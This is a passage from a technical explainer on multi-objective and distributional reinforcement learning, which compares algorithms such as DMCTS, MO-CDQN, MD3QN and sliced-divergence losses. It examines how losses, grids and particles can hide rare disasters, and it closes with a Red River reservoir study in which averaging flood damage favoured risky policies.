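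EUPG's weakness is that it gives every action in a run the same credit. If the agent catches two fish by luck after some pointless steps in the woods, EUPG reinforces the pointless steps too. Such errors take many runs to average out. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) lists high variance and slow learning among the problems of EUPG and its successor MOCAC, and notes that both often learn suboptimal policies.

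Hayes and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that became well known through computer Go. It needs a simulator of the problem. Their basic version is called NLU-MCTS, where NLU stands for non-linear utility. Before each real action, it repeats these steps:

1. Start from the current situation and follow the tree of actions and chance events explored so far. At each choice, prefer actions with a high average utility and actions with few tries.
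2. On reaching an action without any tries, add it to the tree.
3. Continue with random actions until the run ends.
4. Add the simulated rewards to the reward that the agent had really accrued, and apply u to the total.
5. Update the average utility of every action on the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. Ordinary tree search averages future rewards, and the main change is in step 4.

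### A distribution over the wrong thing

Hayes and colleagues also propose distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS), which keeps about 100 running averages of utility for each action in the tree. Each average has an independent 50% chance of including a new result, so the averages differ slightly. Their spread shows the uncertainty about the action's expected utility. Despite its name, DMCTS does not learn return distributions. While planning, the program picks one average at random for each action and follows the action whose pick is highest. Poorly explored actions have a wide spread, so they are sometimes chosen again.

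In one of their own tests, an action returns (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability, and the utility is the product of the two objectives. After 500 updates, all the averages are close to 0.5. The return distribution doesn't narrow, because half of all results are still worth 0 however much data the program collects. So the distribution in DMCTS helps the program explore, but the owner can't use it to find out how often a run fails. Röpke and colleagues make the same distinction.

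In Fishwood, Hayes and colleagues tested each method in 10 trials of 10,000 runs, with 13 steps per run. DMCTS reached the highest utility, followed by NLU-MCTS and then EUPG. C51, which learns the return distribution of a single reward, never settled on a consistent policy.

The experiment gave C51 the utility of each separate reward, and one fish or one piece of wood alone is worth 0. C51 therefore received a reward of 0 at every step and had nothing to learn from, so its failure is not evidence against return distributions. It would have faced a problem it could solve if the state had included the accrued reward and the utility had been given at the end of the run. The comparison with EUPG is also uneven, because tree search can query a simulator repeatedly from the same situation. Hayes and colleagues tried to compensate by giving EUPG extra practice runs from each situation.

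### Planning a day's electricity

The larger test models a city's power supply over 24 hours. The city has a wind turbine and nine fossil-fuel generators, one of which the agent controls. From hour 16 a storm makes the wind uncertain. In each hour from then on, the turbine has a 15% chance of producing 25% less power than planned and a 15% chance of producing 25% more. Otherwise it produces the planned amount. The objectives are cost, emissions and a penalty for breaking the generators' operating limits, and the utility is their product.

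| Method | Average utility after training |
|---|---|
| DMCTS | −1.54 × 10²¹ |
| EUPG | −1.75 × 10²¹ |
| NLU-MCTS | −1.80 × 10²¹ |

DMCTS's final result was about 12% closer to zero than EUPG's. NLU-MCTS learned faster than EUPG but ended slightly worse, so planning ahead with the right utility isn't enough, and how the program explores also matters. C51 again learned nothing useful.

The 12% is hard to interpret in terms of what it would mean for the city, because the utility is an average with no natural unit, and Hayes and colleagues don't report how cost, emissions and violations each changed, or how bad the worst stormy days were. The product is also an odd way to express what a city wants, because a policy that never broke a limit would have a penalty of 0 and so a utility of 0, the best possible score, however much it cost or polluted.

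### Critics that learn whole returns

EUPG has to wait for a run to end before it can learn from it. Many reinforcement learning programs avoid this with a critic, a second network that predicts how the run will turn out, which lets them learn from each step. Under ESR, a critic that predicts the average return vector is useless for a non-linear u. Multi-objective categorical actor-critic (MOCAC), which Reymond and colleagues published in 2023, uses a critic that predicts the joint return distribution, as probabilities on a grid of possible returns. The program can then shift the grid by the accrued reward, apply u to each point and average the results, weighted by those probabilities. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of critic to plan repairs for several components at once.

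With more objectives, such grids soon become too large, like the tables in the vaccine case. Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, Distributional Search with Complex Objectives (DISCO), avoids them. Its critic is a generator, a network that produces random samples of the final return for a given state and accrued reward. A second network learns to distinguish these samples from real returns, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The program estimates an expected utility by drawing samples and averaging u over them.

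DISCO combines this critic with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaZero, a slow tree search finds good actions, a fast network learns to imitate them, and the network then guides the next search. Röpke and colleagues compared DISCO with versions of AlphaZero that use the reduction and predict only expected utility. They used three problems, with five repetitions each:

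- a submarine that looks for treasure and tries to save fuel
- the same submarine, with a 25% chance at each step that a random action replaces the chosen one
- a puzzle in which players remove groups of coloured tiles, with each of three colours as an objective.

For each problem, they tried a linear utility and one equal to the lowest of the weighted objectives, much like the utility in Fishwood. The two kinds of critic did about equally well in most cases, but on the tile puzzle with the second utility, one version that predicted only expected utility was clearly better than its DISCO counterpart. Röpke and colleagues don't yet know why.

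This fits the theorem, since learning the whole distribution is more work and isn't needed for a known u. The case for DISCO therefore rests on its other uses, which Röpke and colleagues had not tested. One is a search that penalises varying results by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, which has the drawback described above. Another is a quick switch to a new utility function. The program tries each action in a simulator, uses the generator to produce likely final returns and picks the action with the best average under the new function. This looks only one step ahead, because the generated returns still depend on following the old policy afterwards. It would probably work for small changes in preferences but do badly with large ones.

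### Guessing many utility functions

All of these methods need u before they start. Cai and colleagues' algorithm, DPMORL, uses the reduction even when u is unknown. It first generates a number of utility functions, then trains one policy for each with a standard single-reward method.

The utility functions are small neural networks whose weights can't be negative, so increasing an objective never lowers utility. To keep the functions from being too similar, the program pushes each one away from its nearest neighbour in both values and slopes. It then adds a small multiple of the average of the objectives to each function, so that utility always rises when an objective improves.

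Cai and colleagues prove that the best policy for any such function is undominated, meaning that no other policy is at least as good for everyone who prefers higher scores. This is the cautious test from the end of the treatment case, not the CDF test used for the DUS. The best policy is undominated because if another policy with a different distribution were at least as good for everyone, it would be strictly better for someone whose utility always rises, and the first policy wouldn't have been the best.

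DPMORL also gives the decision maker a shortlist of any chosen length. Twenty utility functions give at most 20 policies, whereas DIMOQ found 639 in large random problems. But a short list can lack a good policy for some people. The theorem guarantees only that a perfectly trained policy belongs on the list. Someone who puts an extreme penalty on a rare outcome may be far from every function the program generated. Pushing functions apart helps only if the program accounts for the returns where that person's preferences are unusual.

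### MO-CDQN

*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) introduces the most recent of these algorithms, MO-CDQN, which extends C51 to several objectives. For each state and action, a network predicts the joint distribution of future returns on a grid, with 11 points per objective in Fishwood. To choose an action, the program adds the reward accrued so far to each grid point, applies u and computes each action's expected utility. It then samples an action, giving those with higher expected utility a higher probability.

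MO-CDQN can learn from actions it wouldn't have chosen, so Chouaki and colleagues train several learners together, each with its own utility function. At every step each learner proposes an action, the program carries out one at random, and all the learners learn from the result.

They tested this with five utility functions on each of several tasks. In Four-Room, an agent walks through connected rooms and collects up to four items of each of three kinds. In the fruit tree, it makes a series of left or right turns to reach a leaf with a fixed reward vector. The scores are medians over five repetitions, and the last column is the version with shared experience:

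| Task and utility | EUPG | MOCAC | DPMORL | MO-CDQN | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room, product of three objectives | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.85 | 10.12 | 24.64 |
| Fruit tree, product of two objectives | 23.98 | 10.64 | 24.80 | 24.78 | 36.04 |
| Fruit tree, lower of two objectives | 3.07 | 2.04 | 2.99 | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Fruit tree, higher of two objectives | 8.06 | 8.05 | 8.94 | 8.55 | 8.52 |

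The lead in Four-Room is very large. A product is 0 until the agent has collected at least one item of each kind, so a slow learner may get almost no useful feedback. In a separate comparison, MO-CDQN learned a satisfactory policy within 150,000 steps, while the older methods, EUPG and MOCAC, failed to do so even with a million.

The shared version scored 24.64 after 500,000 steps for all five utility functions together, while every other method had 100,000 steps for each. The total is the same, but each learner in the shared version saw five times as much experience. That is an advantage for someone who wants policies for five people, but it doesn't show that a shared learner learns more from each step. The results also vary a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 8.46 for the shared version and 4.88 for plain MO-CDQN. Collecting everything would score 64, so both are still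 far from the ideal.

These tests provide little evidence about rare outcomes. The fruit tree has no chance events, so each path has only one possible return. In Fishwood, where chance matters a great deal, the benefit of MO-CDQN is mostly speed. It needed fewer than 100,000 steps to reach a good policy, while MOCAC needed more than 200,000 to do about as well.

### A gap in how MO-CDQN learns

MO-CDQN uses accrued reward when it acts, but apparently not when it learns. After a step with reward r, the program updates its prediction towards r + γz, where z is a return from the next state. It assumes the next action will be the one with the highest average of u(r + γz). This leaves out the reward accrued before that step, although the program stores it with each experience. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule in its appendix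 pseudocode, and the 2026 version, which has the same title, defines the update in the same way.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. The utility is the product of two objectives, and discounting is slight enough to ignore. The agent has only one available first move, which earns (4, 0). It can then stop and receive (1, 3), or continue without a reward to a state where it chooses between rewards of (2, 2) and (0, 4).

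| Plan after the first move | Return | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | (5, 3) | 15 |
| Continue, then take (2, 2) | (6, 2) | 12 |
| Continue, then take (0, 4) | (4, 4) | 16 |

The last plan is the best. But when MO-CDQN learns the outcome of continuing, it compares 2 × 2 = 4 with 0 × 4 = 0 and records (2, 2). An agent that already has (4, 0) therefore expects 6 × 2 = 12 from continuing, and it stops.

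In 2025, Chouaki and colleagues checked the learned distributions on a toy problem where one action returns (11, 1) or (1, 11) with equal probability. MO-CDQN estimated the probabilities at 0.52 and 0.48. The gap couldn't appear in that test because the agent has only one action in every state after the first.

The 2026 paper also has a theorem that the learned distributions have the best possible expected utility if γK < 1, where K is the largest change in utility per unit of change in the return. The theorem doesn't cover the most impressive result, which is in Four-Room. With the product utility used there, K is 16, because one more item of a kind adds 4 × 4 to the utility when the agent has four of each of the others. To meet the condition, γ would have to be below 1/16, which would make the agent ignore almost everything beyond the next step.

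A deeper problem with the condition is that K depends on the units of utility. Dividing u by 100 divides K by 100 without changing anyone's preferences. In the example with (4, 0), K would then be at most 0.06, so the condition would hold for every γ below 1. MO-CDQN would still learn the wrong continuation, because the rescaling doesn't change which option looks better. The guarantee therefore can't be correct as stated.

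The units of utility also affect how the agent behaves. MO-CDQN picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected utility. In Fishwood, with two pieces of wood, no fish and one step left, the expected utility is 0.25 for fishing and 0 for the other action, so the agent would go fishing only 56% of the time. If u were 100 times smaller, it would choose almost at random.

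The reduction theorem suggests closing the gap by giving the network the accrued reward b as an input and having the update assume the next action is the one with the highest average of u(b + r + γz), adjusted for discounting. DISCO already gives its critic the accrued reward. MO-CDQN's good results suggest that the gap did little harm in those tests, though a corrected version might do even better.

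Accrued reward is harder to use when several agents work together, because they may not know the total. If one person fishes and another gathers wood out of sight, the fisher can't tell whether there will be enough wood to cook the next fish. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, identify this as a key obstacle to letting each agent learn and act on its own. They address it by having the agents communicate.

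## Linked rewards: learning the joint distribution

A remote clinic needs electricity and clean water every day. It can run both from one generator, which breaks down on one day in 100. Or it can install two separate systems, each of which is shut down for maintenance on one day in 100, never on the same day. Each supply scores 1 on a day it works and 0 on a day it doesn't.

| Policy | Power and water | Power only | Water only | Neither |
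|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate systems | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Each supply works on 99% of days under either policy, so the two policies have the same marginal distributions and the same expected value vector, (0.99, 0.99). However, only the generator policy ever leaves the clinic with neither supply working.

A program that stores a separate distribution for each objective can't distinguish these policies. If it treats the objectives as independent, it calculates the chance of losing both as 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That is too high for the separate systems and 100 times too low for the generator. Based on the marginals alone, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

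The link between power and water doesn't affect expected utility if utility is one term for power plus one term for water, however curved each term is. But a clinic that can get through a day with either supply, and has to evacuate its patients only if both fail, needs to know how often they fail together.

### A maze with three requirements

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the difference in a maze with red, green and blue blocks. The agent had to earn a discounted return above 0.6 in every colour. Each block was worth 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so the agent had to reach one block of each colour within about 50 steps.

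One program learned the joint distribution and chose the action with the highest probability of meeting all three requirements. Two others learned a separate distribution for each colour, then maximised either the sum or the product of the three probabilities. The program with the joint distribution succeeded significantly more often. Two invented routes illustrate how the others can go wrong:

| Route | Possible results | Sum | Product | Chance of all three |
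|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | All three colours at 50%; none at 50% | 1.5 | 0.125 | 50% |
| Two out of three | A random pair of colours, always | 2 | 0.296 | 0% |

Both the sum and the product favour the route that never succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues write the rule for choosing actions in terms of future return only. An agent that has already found a red block should also count that block, as in the Fishwood case.

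### How MD3QN learns a joint distribution

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm Multi-Dimensional Distributional DQN (MD3QN). It extends DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and relies on the distributional Bellman recursion from the Space Traders case.

The multivariate Bellman operator applies this recursion to an estimate of the joint return distribution for every state and action, which produces a better estimate.

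To prove that the guesses improve, Zhang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving a probability p over a distance D takes p × D of work. The distance between two complete guesses, μ and ν, is the largest Wasserstein distance at any state and action. Applying the operator T to both guesses has three effects:

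- Adding the same reward to both distributions leaves the distance unchanged.
- Multiplying all returns by γ multiplies the distance by γ.
- Mixing both sides with the same probabilities never gives more than the largest distance between the parts.

Together these give

distance(Tμ, Tν) ≤ γ × distance(μ, ν)

Applying T leaves the true return distributions unchanged, so each application brings any guess closer to them. With γ = 0.99, about 460 applications reduce the error to 1% of its original size.

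This proof is for a fixed policy. For a policy that changes during learning, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the average of the total reward converges, which guarantees nothing about the tail.

A program that learns from experience can't apply T exactly, because it observes only one next state at a time. MD3QN's network outputs 200 particles for each action, and each particle is one possible return vector. After an observed step, the algorithm does the following:

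1. Choose the next action. When MD3QN is improving its policy, this is the action with the highest average total reward.
2. Take the 200 particles for that action in the next state, multiply them by γ and add the observed reward vector. These are the targets.
3. Adjust the network so that its particles for the original state and action become more like the targets.

The third step needs a measure of how different two sets of particles are. MD3QN uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of points within each set with the similarity of points across the two sets:

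MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction, Y and Y′ are draws from the target, and k is a similarity score, or kernel. MD3QN uses Gaussian kernels, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/w), which equal 1 for identical points and are close to 0 for points much further apart than √w. If the two distributions are the same, a draw from the prediction is on average as similar to a draw from the target as to another draw from the prediction, and the terms cancel. With Gaussian kernels, MMD is zero only in that case.

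For the clinic's two policies and w = 1, MMD² is about 0.00016. So the loss can distinguish policies with the same marginals, but its value is small here because these two differ on so few days.

### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested the learned distributions in three more mazes, with an agent that moved at random. In one, collecting the reward on one side made the other unreachable. In another, the agent got both rewards or neither. The third had four rewards with more complicated links. MD3QN received only 84-by-84-pixel images of the maze and trained on 1.25 million of them. In all three mazes, its particles closely matched samples of the agent's real returns, including the links between rewards.

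The network's design strongly affected how closely the learned distribution matched the true one. The final version had an MMD of 0.026, while two designs that generate returns from random noise had 0.204 and 1.541. The result also depended on the kernels. MD3QN sums 17 of them, with w from 1/256 to 256. Using only values of w from 1 to 10 raised the MMD to 1.348, probably because the rewards in these mazes are at most 1 and such wide kernels treat most returns as nearly identical.

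Zhang and colleagues also tested MD3QN on six Atari games, splitting each score into parts, such as points for killing a monster and points for eating beans. MD3QN matched or beat an older method that learns a separate average for each part. In several games it did not beat MMDQN, which learns only the distribution of the total score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the joint distribution may have little to do with performance in these games. That is plausible, because MD3QN picks the action with the highest average total, which can be calculated by adding the averages of the parts.

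### Which algorithms provably converge

The contraction proof covers the exact operator, not a network with 200 particles. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for algorithms that can actually run. Their results are for fixed policies and problems with few enough states to list in a table:

- **Planning on a grid.** The program knows the transition probabilities and stores a probability for each point of a grid of returns. After each Bellman step, it replaces the result with the closest distribution on the grid, as measured by MMD. It converges to a single answer, which approaches the true distribution as the grid gets finer.
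- **Planning with particles.** For each state, the program draws m random next states, takes one particle from each, discounts it and adds the reward. After a suitable number of rounds, the result is accurate with high probability.
- **Learning on a grid.** The program doesn't know the transition probabilities and learns from observed steps. It converges with probability 1, but only if the grid may contain negative "probabilities".

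The list does not include methods that learn with particles, such as MD3QN. Their particles may get stuck, because a small move can increase the loss even when a large one would reduce it.

For a kernel based on ordinary distance, Wiltzer and colleagues give bounds on the MMD error that grow with the number of objectives d as follows, leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on d or m:

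Grid with m points: d^(1/4) / √(m^(1/d) − 2)

Planning with m particles: √d / √m

The term m^(1/d) is the number of grid points per objective. Keeping it at 21 takes 441 points for two objectives, 9,261 for three and about 86 million for six. With particles, doubling the number of objectives only doubles the number of particles required.

Wiltzer and colleagues compared the two ways of learning from samples, the grid and particles, on 100 random problems with two objectives. They measured how well each learned joint distribution predicted the distributions of weighted sums of the rewards. The grid became much more accurate as they added points. Particles did well in small numbers, but adding more helped little. Some particles clustered together, and others got stuck where real returns are rare. With three objectives, the grid could still do better than particles but needed far more points.

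### Why the one-dimensional method breaks

After a Bellman step, most returns fall between grid points. With one objective, the standard method splits each return's probability between the two neighbouring grid points. Projecting a mixture of two distributions onto the grid then gives the same result as projecting each one and mixing afterwards. Learning from samples depends on this property, because the program projects one observed outcome at a time and averages the results.

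With two or more objectives, the property fails if the program chooses the grid distribution closest in MMD. Wiltzer and colleagues give an example on a 4 × 4 grid, with 80% of the probability at (1.5, 1.5) and 20% at (2.5, 0). Projecting the mixture gives the point (2, 1) a probability of 0.206, while projecting the two parts separately and then mixing them gives it 0.241. A program that learns from samples would therefore have a different target from one that plans with known probabilities.

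The failure comes from requiring that no probability be negative. Wiltzer and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the numbers add up to 1, which restores the property their convergence proof needs. The table might then give a disaster a probability of −0.2%, but the program can convert the final table into ordinary probabilities, with roughly the same error bound when γ is close to 1.

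### Comparing distributions one direction at a time

The clinic's policies have the same distribution of power scores and the same distribution of water scores, but the distribution of the total differs. The total is 0 on 1% of days with the generator and never below 1 with separate systems. More generally, two joint distributions are identical exactly when every weighted sum of the objectives has the same distribution under both.

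*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) builds its losses on this fact. A sliced divergence uses random sets of weights, called directions. For each direction, it computes the weighted sum of each particle's components and compares the resulting one-dimensional distributions, then averages the results over all directions. With n particles and L directions, a sliced Wasserstein distance takes about L × n log n operations, because it only requires sorting the sums. Computing the exact distance in several dimensions can take about n³ log n operations.

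Their main theorem extends the contraction property from one dimension to several. If a one-dimensional distance doesn't grow when both distributions shift equally, shrinks when all returns shrink, and doesn't grow under mixing, then the Bellman operator contracts in the sliced version by the same factor as in one dimension. The factor is γ for the Wasserstein distance and √γ for the Cramér distance, which measures the gap between two CDFs. Debes and Tuytelaars note that the mixtures of Gaussian kernels used by MD3QN have no such guarantee with several objectives.

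Some problems discount the objectives at different rates or let one feed into another, so a matrix replaces γ. Random slicing and the usual versions of MMD may then fail to contract at the rate expected from the matrix's size. Max-slicing, a variant that uses only the direction with the largest difference, does contract at that rate. However, it tends to exaggerate the difference because it chooses the direction using the same random particles that it then compares. Similarly, the larger of two noisy numbers is usually positive even if both average zero.

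### Losses that erase the tail during training

A loss can contract in theory and still teach a network the wrong distribution. The risky policy from the first section has a safety return of −1000 in one run out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has to learn this distribution Y from one observed outcome at a time. If X is its prediction and F is the CDF of X, the average loss over many observations is:

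Wasserstein-1: E|X − Y|, which is lowest if X is always 0, the median

Squared Wasserstein-2: E[(X − Y)²], which is lowest if X is always −1, the mean

Squared Cramér: ∫ E[(F(t) − 1{Y ≤ t})²] dt, which is lowest if F(t) = P(Y ≤ t)

Wasserstein-2 squares the distance each bit of probability moves. In the last line, 1{Y ≤ t} is 1 if Y is at most t and 0 otherwise. Only the Cramér loss leads to the right distribution. Wasserstein-1 removes the disaster from the learned distribution, and squared Wasserstein-2 gives the risky policy the same distribution as the steady one. The Wasserstein losses go wrong because their gradients are biased when each update uses a single sample. Squared MMD doesn't have this problem, and neither do the sliced versions of Cramér and squared MMD.

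Debes and Tuytelaars tested this on a chain of states in which the agent moves forward with 90% probability and otherwise returns to the start. The Wasserstein and max-sliced losses produced much worse distributions when the program learned from one next state at a time. Most of this disadvantage disappeared when the program used the known probabilities to build almost exact targets. In the three mazes designed by Zhang and colleagues, sliced Cramér and sliced MMD were about as accurate as ordinary MMD.

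Sliced Wasserstein-2 scored very well in the Atari games, even though it had learned poor distributions elsewhere. A network that collapses to the mean can still pick the action with the best mean, so a high game score is weak evidence that a program has learned the tail. Debes and Tuytelaars recommend sliced Cramér as the default for learning distributions.

### What a small loss can hide

A model trained to match the right distribution can still miss a rare outcome if leaving it out hardly changes the loss. Suppose a model predicts a safety return of 0 every time, but the true return is −D with probability p. For p = 0.001 and D = 1,000, the last column shows how far off every ordinary prediction would have to be to add as much loss as missing the disaster.

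| Loss | Cost of missing the disaster | With p = 0.001 and D = 1,000 | Equivalent error on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | pD | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Wasserstein-2 | pD² | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| Squared Cramér | p²D | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MMD² with one Gaussian kernel, w = 1 | 2p² | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

The Cramér and MMD losses penalize missing the disaster only as much as an error of 0.001 on every run. Slicing over two objectives reduces the Cramér penalty to about 64% of the value in the table. The Gaussian kernel also gives the same penalty for missing a distant disaster whether its value is −1,000 or −1,000,000. The two Wasserstein losses give the disaster much more weight, but unlike the other two, they remove it from the learned distribution when a program learns from single samples.

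With MD3QN's 17 kernels, leaving out a distant outcome of probability p adds at most about 5.8p to the MMD. The error of 0.026 in the mazes could therefore come from missing an outcome with a probability of about 0.45%. The convergence proofs of Wiltzer and colleagues have a similar limitation. In their simplest case, missing the disaster adds p²D to MMD², as with the Cramér loss.

A small Wasserstein-1 distance can still allow a large error in the tail. The distance limits the error in each objective's average, but the error in CVaR, the average over the worst share α of runs, can be as large as the distance divided by α. With a distance of 0.1, the average of the worst 0.1% of runs can be off by 100.

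Many grid methods use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which becomes infinite if the model gives a possible outcome a probability of zero. Training therefore keeps the disaster's probability above zero. But if the true probability is one in 1,000, estimating it at one in 10,000 adds only 0.0014 to the divergence, however bad the disaster is.

### Grids, particles and generative networks

The way a program stores a distribution can also remove or distort the tail. Besides grids and particles, a program can use a generative network, like the one in DISCO from the Fishwood case. *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN* (Freirich, Meir and Tamar, 2018) introduced this approach for several rewards. It trains a generator together with a critic, a second network that estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance between the generator's returns and the Bellman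 targets.

Freirich and colleagues tested their method on a maze of four rooms with eight kinds of reward, two in each room. An agent that moves at random usually stays in one room for a long time, so the returns for that room's two rewards should be high together while the rest are low. The generated returns had this pattern, although the paper shows it only in plots and gives no measure of error. A grid with 51 points per reward, as in C51, would have needed about 46 trillion cells.

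| | Grid | Particles | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for three objectives, per state and action | 9,261 probabilities, at 21 points per objective | 600 numbers, for 200 particles | Shared network weights; samples on demand |
| Smallest probability above zero | No fixed limit | 0.5%, for 200 particles | No fixed limit, but rare outcomes take many samples to find |
| Outcome beyond the expected range | Moves to the edge of the grid | A particle can move there | The network can produce it |

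A grid with a fixed number of points trades detail for range. Suppose 21 points cover safety returns from −100 to 0. The risky policy's −1,000 is then recorded as −100, and its average harm falls from 1 to 0.1. The steady policy still has an average harm of 1, so the risky policy looks ten times safer. If the same 21 points cover −1,000 to 0, they are 50 apart. The steady policy's certain −1 becomes a 98% chance of 0 and a 2% chance of −50, though the policy never returns −50. Wiltzer and colleagues avoid cutting off outcomes by assuming that rewards are bounded and the grid covers every possible return. With γ = 0.99, that range is 100 times the largest single-step reward, so 21 points would be five such rewards apart.

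With 200 equally weighted particles, an outcome has a probability of either 0 or at least 0.5%. For a distant disaster with a true probability of 0.1%, the loss, MMD², is proportional to the square of the error in that probability. Placing one particle there gives an error of 0.4 percentage points and placing none gives 0.1, so the loss is 16 times larger with the particle. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore leave the disaster out unless it had more than 500 particles.

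A generative network has no such threshold, but 200 samples from it would miss the same disaster 82% of the time. Training the network is also less reliable. Debes and Tuytelaars point out that a learned critic's estimate can differ substantially from the true Wasserstein distance, which weakens any guarantee based on that distance.

Tables of exact outcomes, such as those of DIMOQ in the treatment case, avoid these limits only until the program rounds and merges their entries. Rounding to three decimals turns a probability of 0.0004 into 0. If that risk arises at each of ten steps, the total risk is 0.4%, and rounding at every step removes all of it. Merging can also remove rare outcomes. If a program treats distributions as equal when their CDFs differ by less than 0.01, it may use a safe policy's distribution to represent another policy with a 0.5% chance of disaster.

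Tracking a disaster as a separate objective can avoid most of these problems, but only if someone has thought to define that disaster in advance. The clinic could add a third objective that is −1 on days when it loses both supplies and 0 on all other days. The average of this objective is minus the probability of losing both, which gives −0.01 for the generator and 0 for the separate systems. Even an expected value vector would then distinguish the two policies.

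## The Red River reservoirs: expected flood damage and catastrophic floods

Hanoi lies in the delta of the Red River, behind dikes that hold back water up to a level of 13.4 metres. Four large reservoirs upstream generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect the city from floods. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) searched for good ways to run all four together, repeating the search with four different mathematical formulations of the same goals. The formulation meant to be most cautious about floods used average flood damage, and its policies produced plenty of hydropower but left Hanoi more exposed to catastrophic floods.

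The goals conflict over how much water the reservoirs should hold. A fuller reservoir generates more power from each cubic metre, because the water falls further, and stores more water for farmers in the dry season, but it has less room to catch a flood. The second-largest reservoir, Hoa Binh, matters most for Hanoi because it is the last one before the city on the largest tributary. Its designers meant it to lower the highest flood on record from 14.8 metres to 13.3 metres, only 10 centimetres below the top of the dikes.

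### Simulating and searching

Quinn and colleagues had 51 years of flow records, too few to contain many extreme floods, so they generated artificial records that preserve the historical links between months and between tributaries. A program simulated the reservoirs day by day, and neural networks estimated the water level at Hanoi. The networks approximate a detailed hydraulic model, and they reduce the time needed to simulate 20 years of operation from a few days to a few seconds.

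Each policy is a formula with 176 adjustable numbers that sets each reservoir's release for the day based on the water stored in each reservoir, the total inflow and the date. Quinn and colleagues searched for good policies with Borg, an evolutionary algorithm that simulates many candidates, discards the Pareto-dominated ones, and combines and mutates the rest to produce more. Each search tried about 32 million candidates and ended with an approximate Pareto front.

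Borg scores a complete simulation, so an objective can be the highest water level of the year or a bad percentile over many years. Dynamic programming, the traditional method, requires objectives that add up over time, which favours averages. For example, *Learning-based hierarchical control of water reservoir systems* (2020) uses dynamic programming to plan releases from Hoa Binh. It measures flooding as the squared height of the water above a threshold at Hanoi, averaged over all days.

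### Four statements of the same goals

| Formulation | Simulation | Hydropower and water shortage | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | Average over each run, then the worst of the 50 | Average damage over each run, then the worst of the 50 |
| Worst first percentile | 1,000 runs of one year | Average over each year, then the level that only 1% of years fall short of | Highest water level of each year, then the level that only 1% of years exceed |
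| Expected value | 1,000 runs of one year | Average over all years | Same as for the worst first percentile |
| Expected value and standard deviation | 1,000 runs of one year | Average over all years, plus the standard deviation of yearly hydropower | Same as for the worst first percentile |

The last three formulations also include the time Hanoi's water level takes to fall back below 6 metres, and they exclude any policy whose 100-year flood would overtop the dikes. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in a given year.

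The formulations' names are slightly misleading, because average flood damage appears only in the worst-case formulation. The expected value formulation omits it because floods are no concern in an average year. The worst-case formulation gives each day a penalty that is zero up to a water level of 6 metres, rises linearly to 75,000 points at 11.25 metres, and then grows with the fourth power of the level. Vietnam's flood and storm committee suggested this function, and Quinn and colleagues intended it to be extremely risk-averse. The program averages the penalty over the 7,300 days of each run and keeps the worst of the 50 averages.

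### How the policies failed

Quinn and colleagues then tested every policy on 100 times as many simulated years and scored it on the objectives of all four formulations. Under several of the worst-case policies, the 100-year flood rose above 13.4 metres, although the same policies did well on every measure of hydropower. The search with percentiles found policies that kept the 100-year flood below the top of the dikes in both the original and the new simulations, but these policies produced less power.

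A compromise policy from the worst-case front shows how this happens:

1. Early in the monsoon, it stores most of the water that arrives. The level at Hanoi stays low, which keeps the flood penalty low, and the deep reservoirs produce more power.
2. It keeps Hoa Binh high and relies on Thac Ba, a reservoir a third of the size, for flood protection.
3. Once the large reservoirs are full, they have to pass on whatever flows in, so the level at Hanoi rises quickly. In an ordinary year this does little harm.
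4. In a very wet year the water overtops the dikes, sometimes while the smaller reservoirs still have room.
5. The average spreads the damage over 20 years, including dry years with almost none.

The corresponding percentile policy releases water throughout the monsoon. The water level in Hanoi usually rises to about 6 metres and stays there, while the reservoirs keep some space free. Under this policy, water overtops the dikes only when all four reservoirs are full. The percentile policy that is best for flood protection allows even more days above 6 metres to reduce the number above 11.25 metres.

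The penalty function can assign a large penalty to this caution. Suppose keeping space free means that Hanoi's water stands at 7 metres instead of 6 for 100 days a year. Each of those days adds 75,000 / 5.25, or about 14,300 points, to the penalty, which comes to 28.6 million over 20 years. A policy that fills the reservoirs avoids this penalty, but if it causes one flood with a total penalty of 28.6 million, both policies have the same average damage. The policy that fills the reservoirs also produces more power in all 20 years, so if farms do equally well under both, it Pareto dominates the cautious one.

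### How much of this is due to averaging

The formulation applies the fourth-power penalty to each day's level before averaging, as ESR would, so a large flood should weigh heavily in the average. The percentile policies also had low average damage in the new simulations, although the search did not optimize for it. Low average damage and protection from the 100-year flood were therefore compatible here. The 1,000 simulated years probably caused at least part of the problem by giving a poor estimate of the damage.

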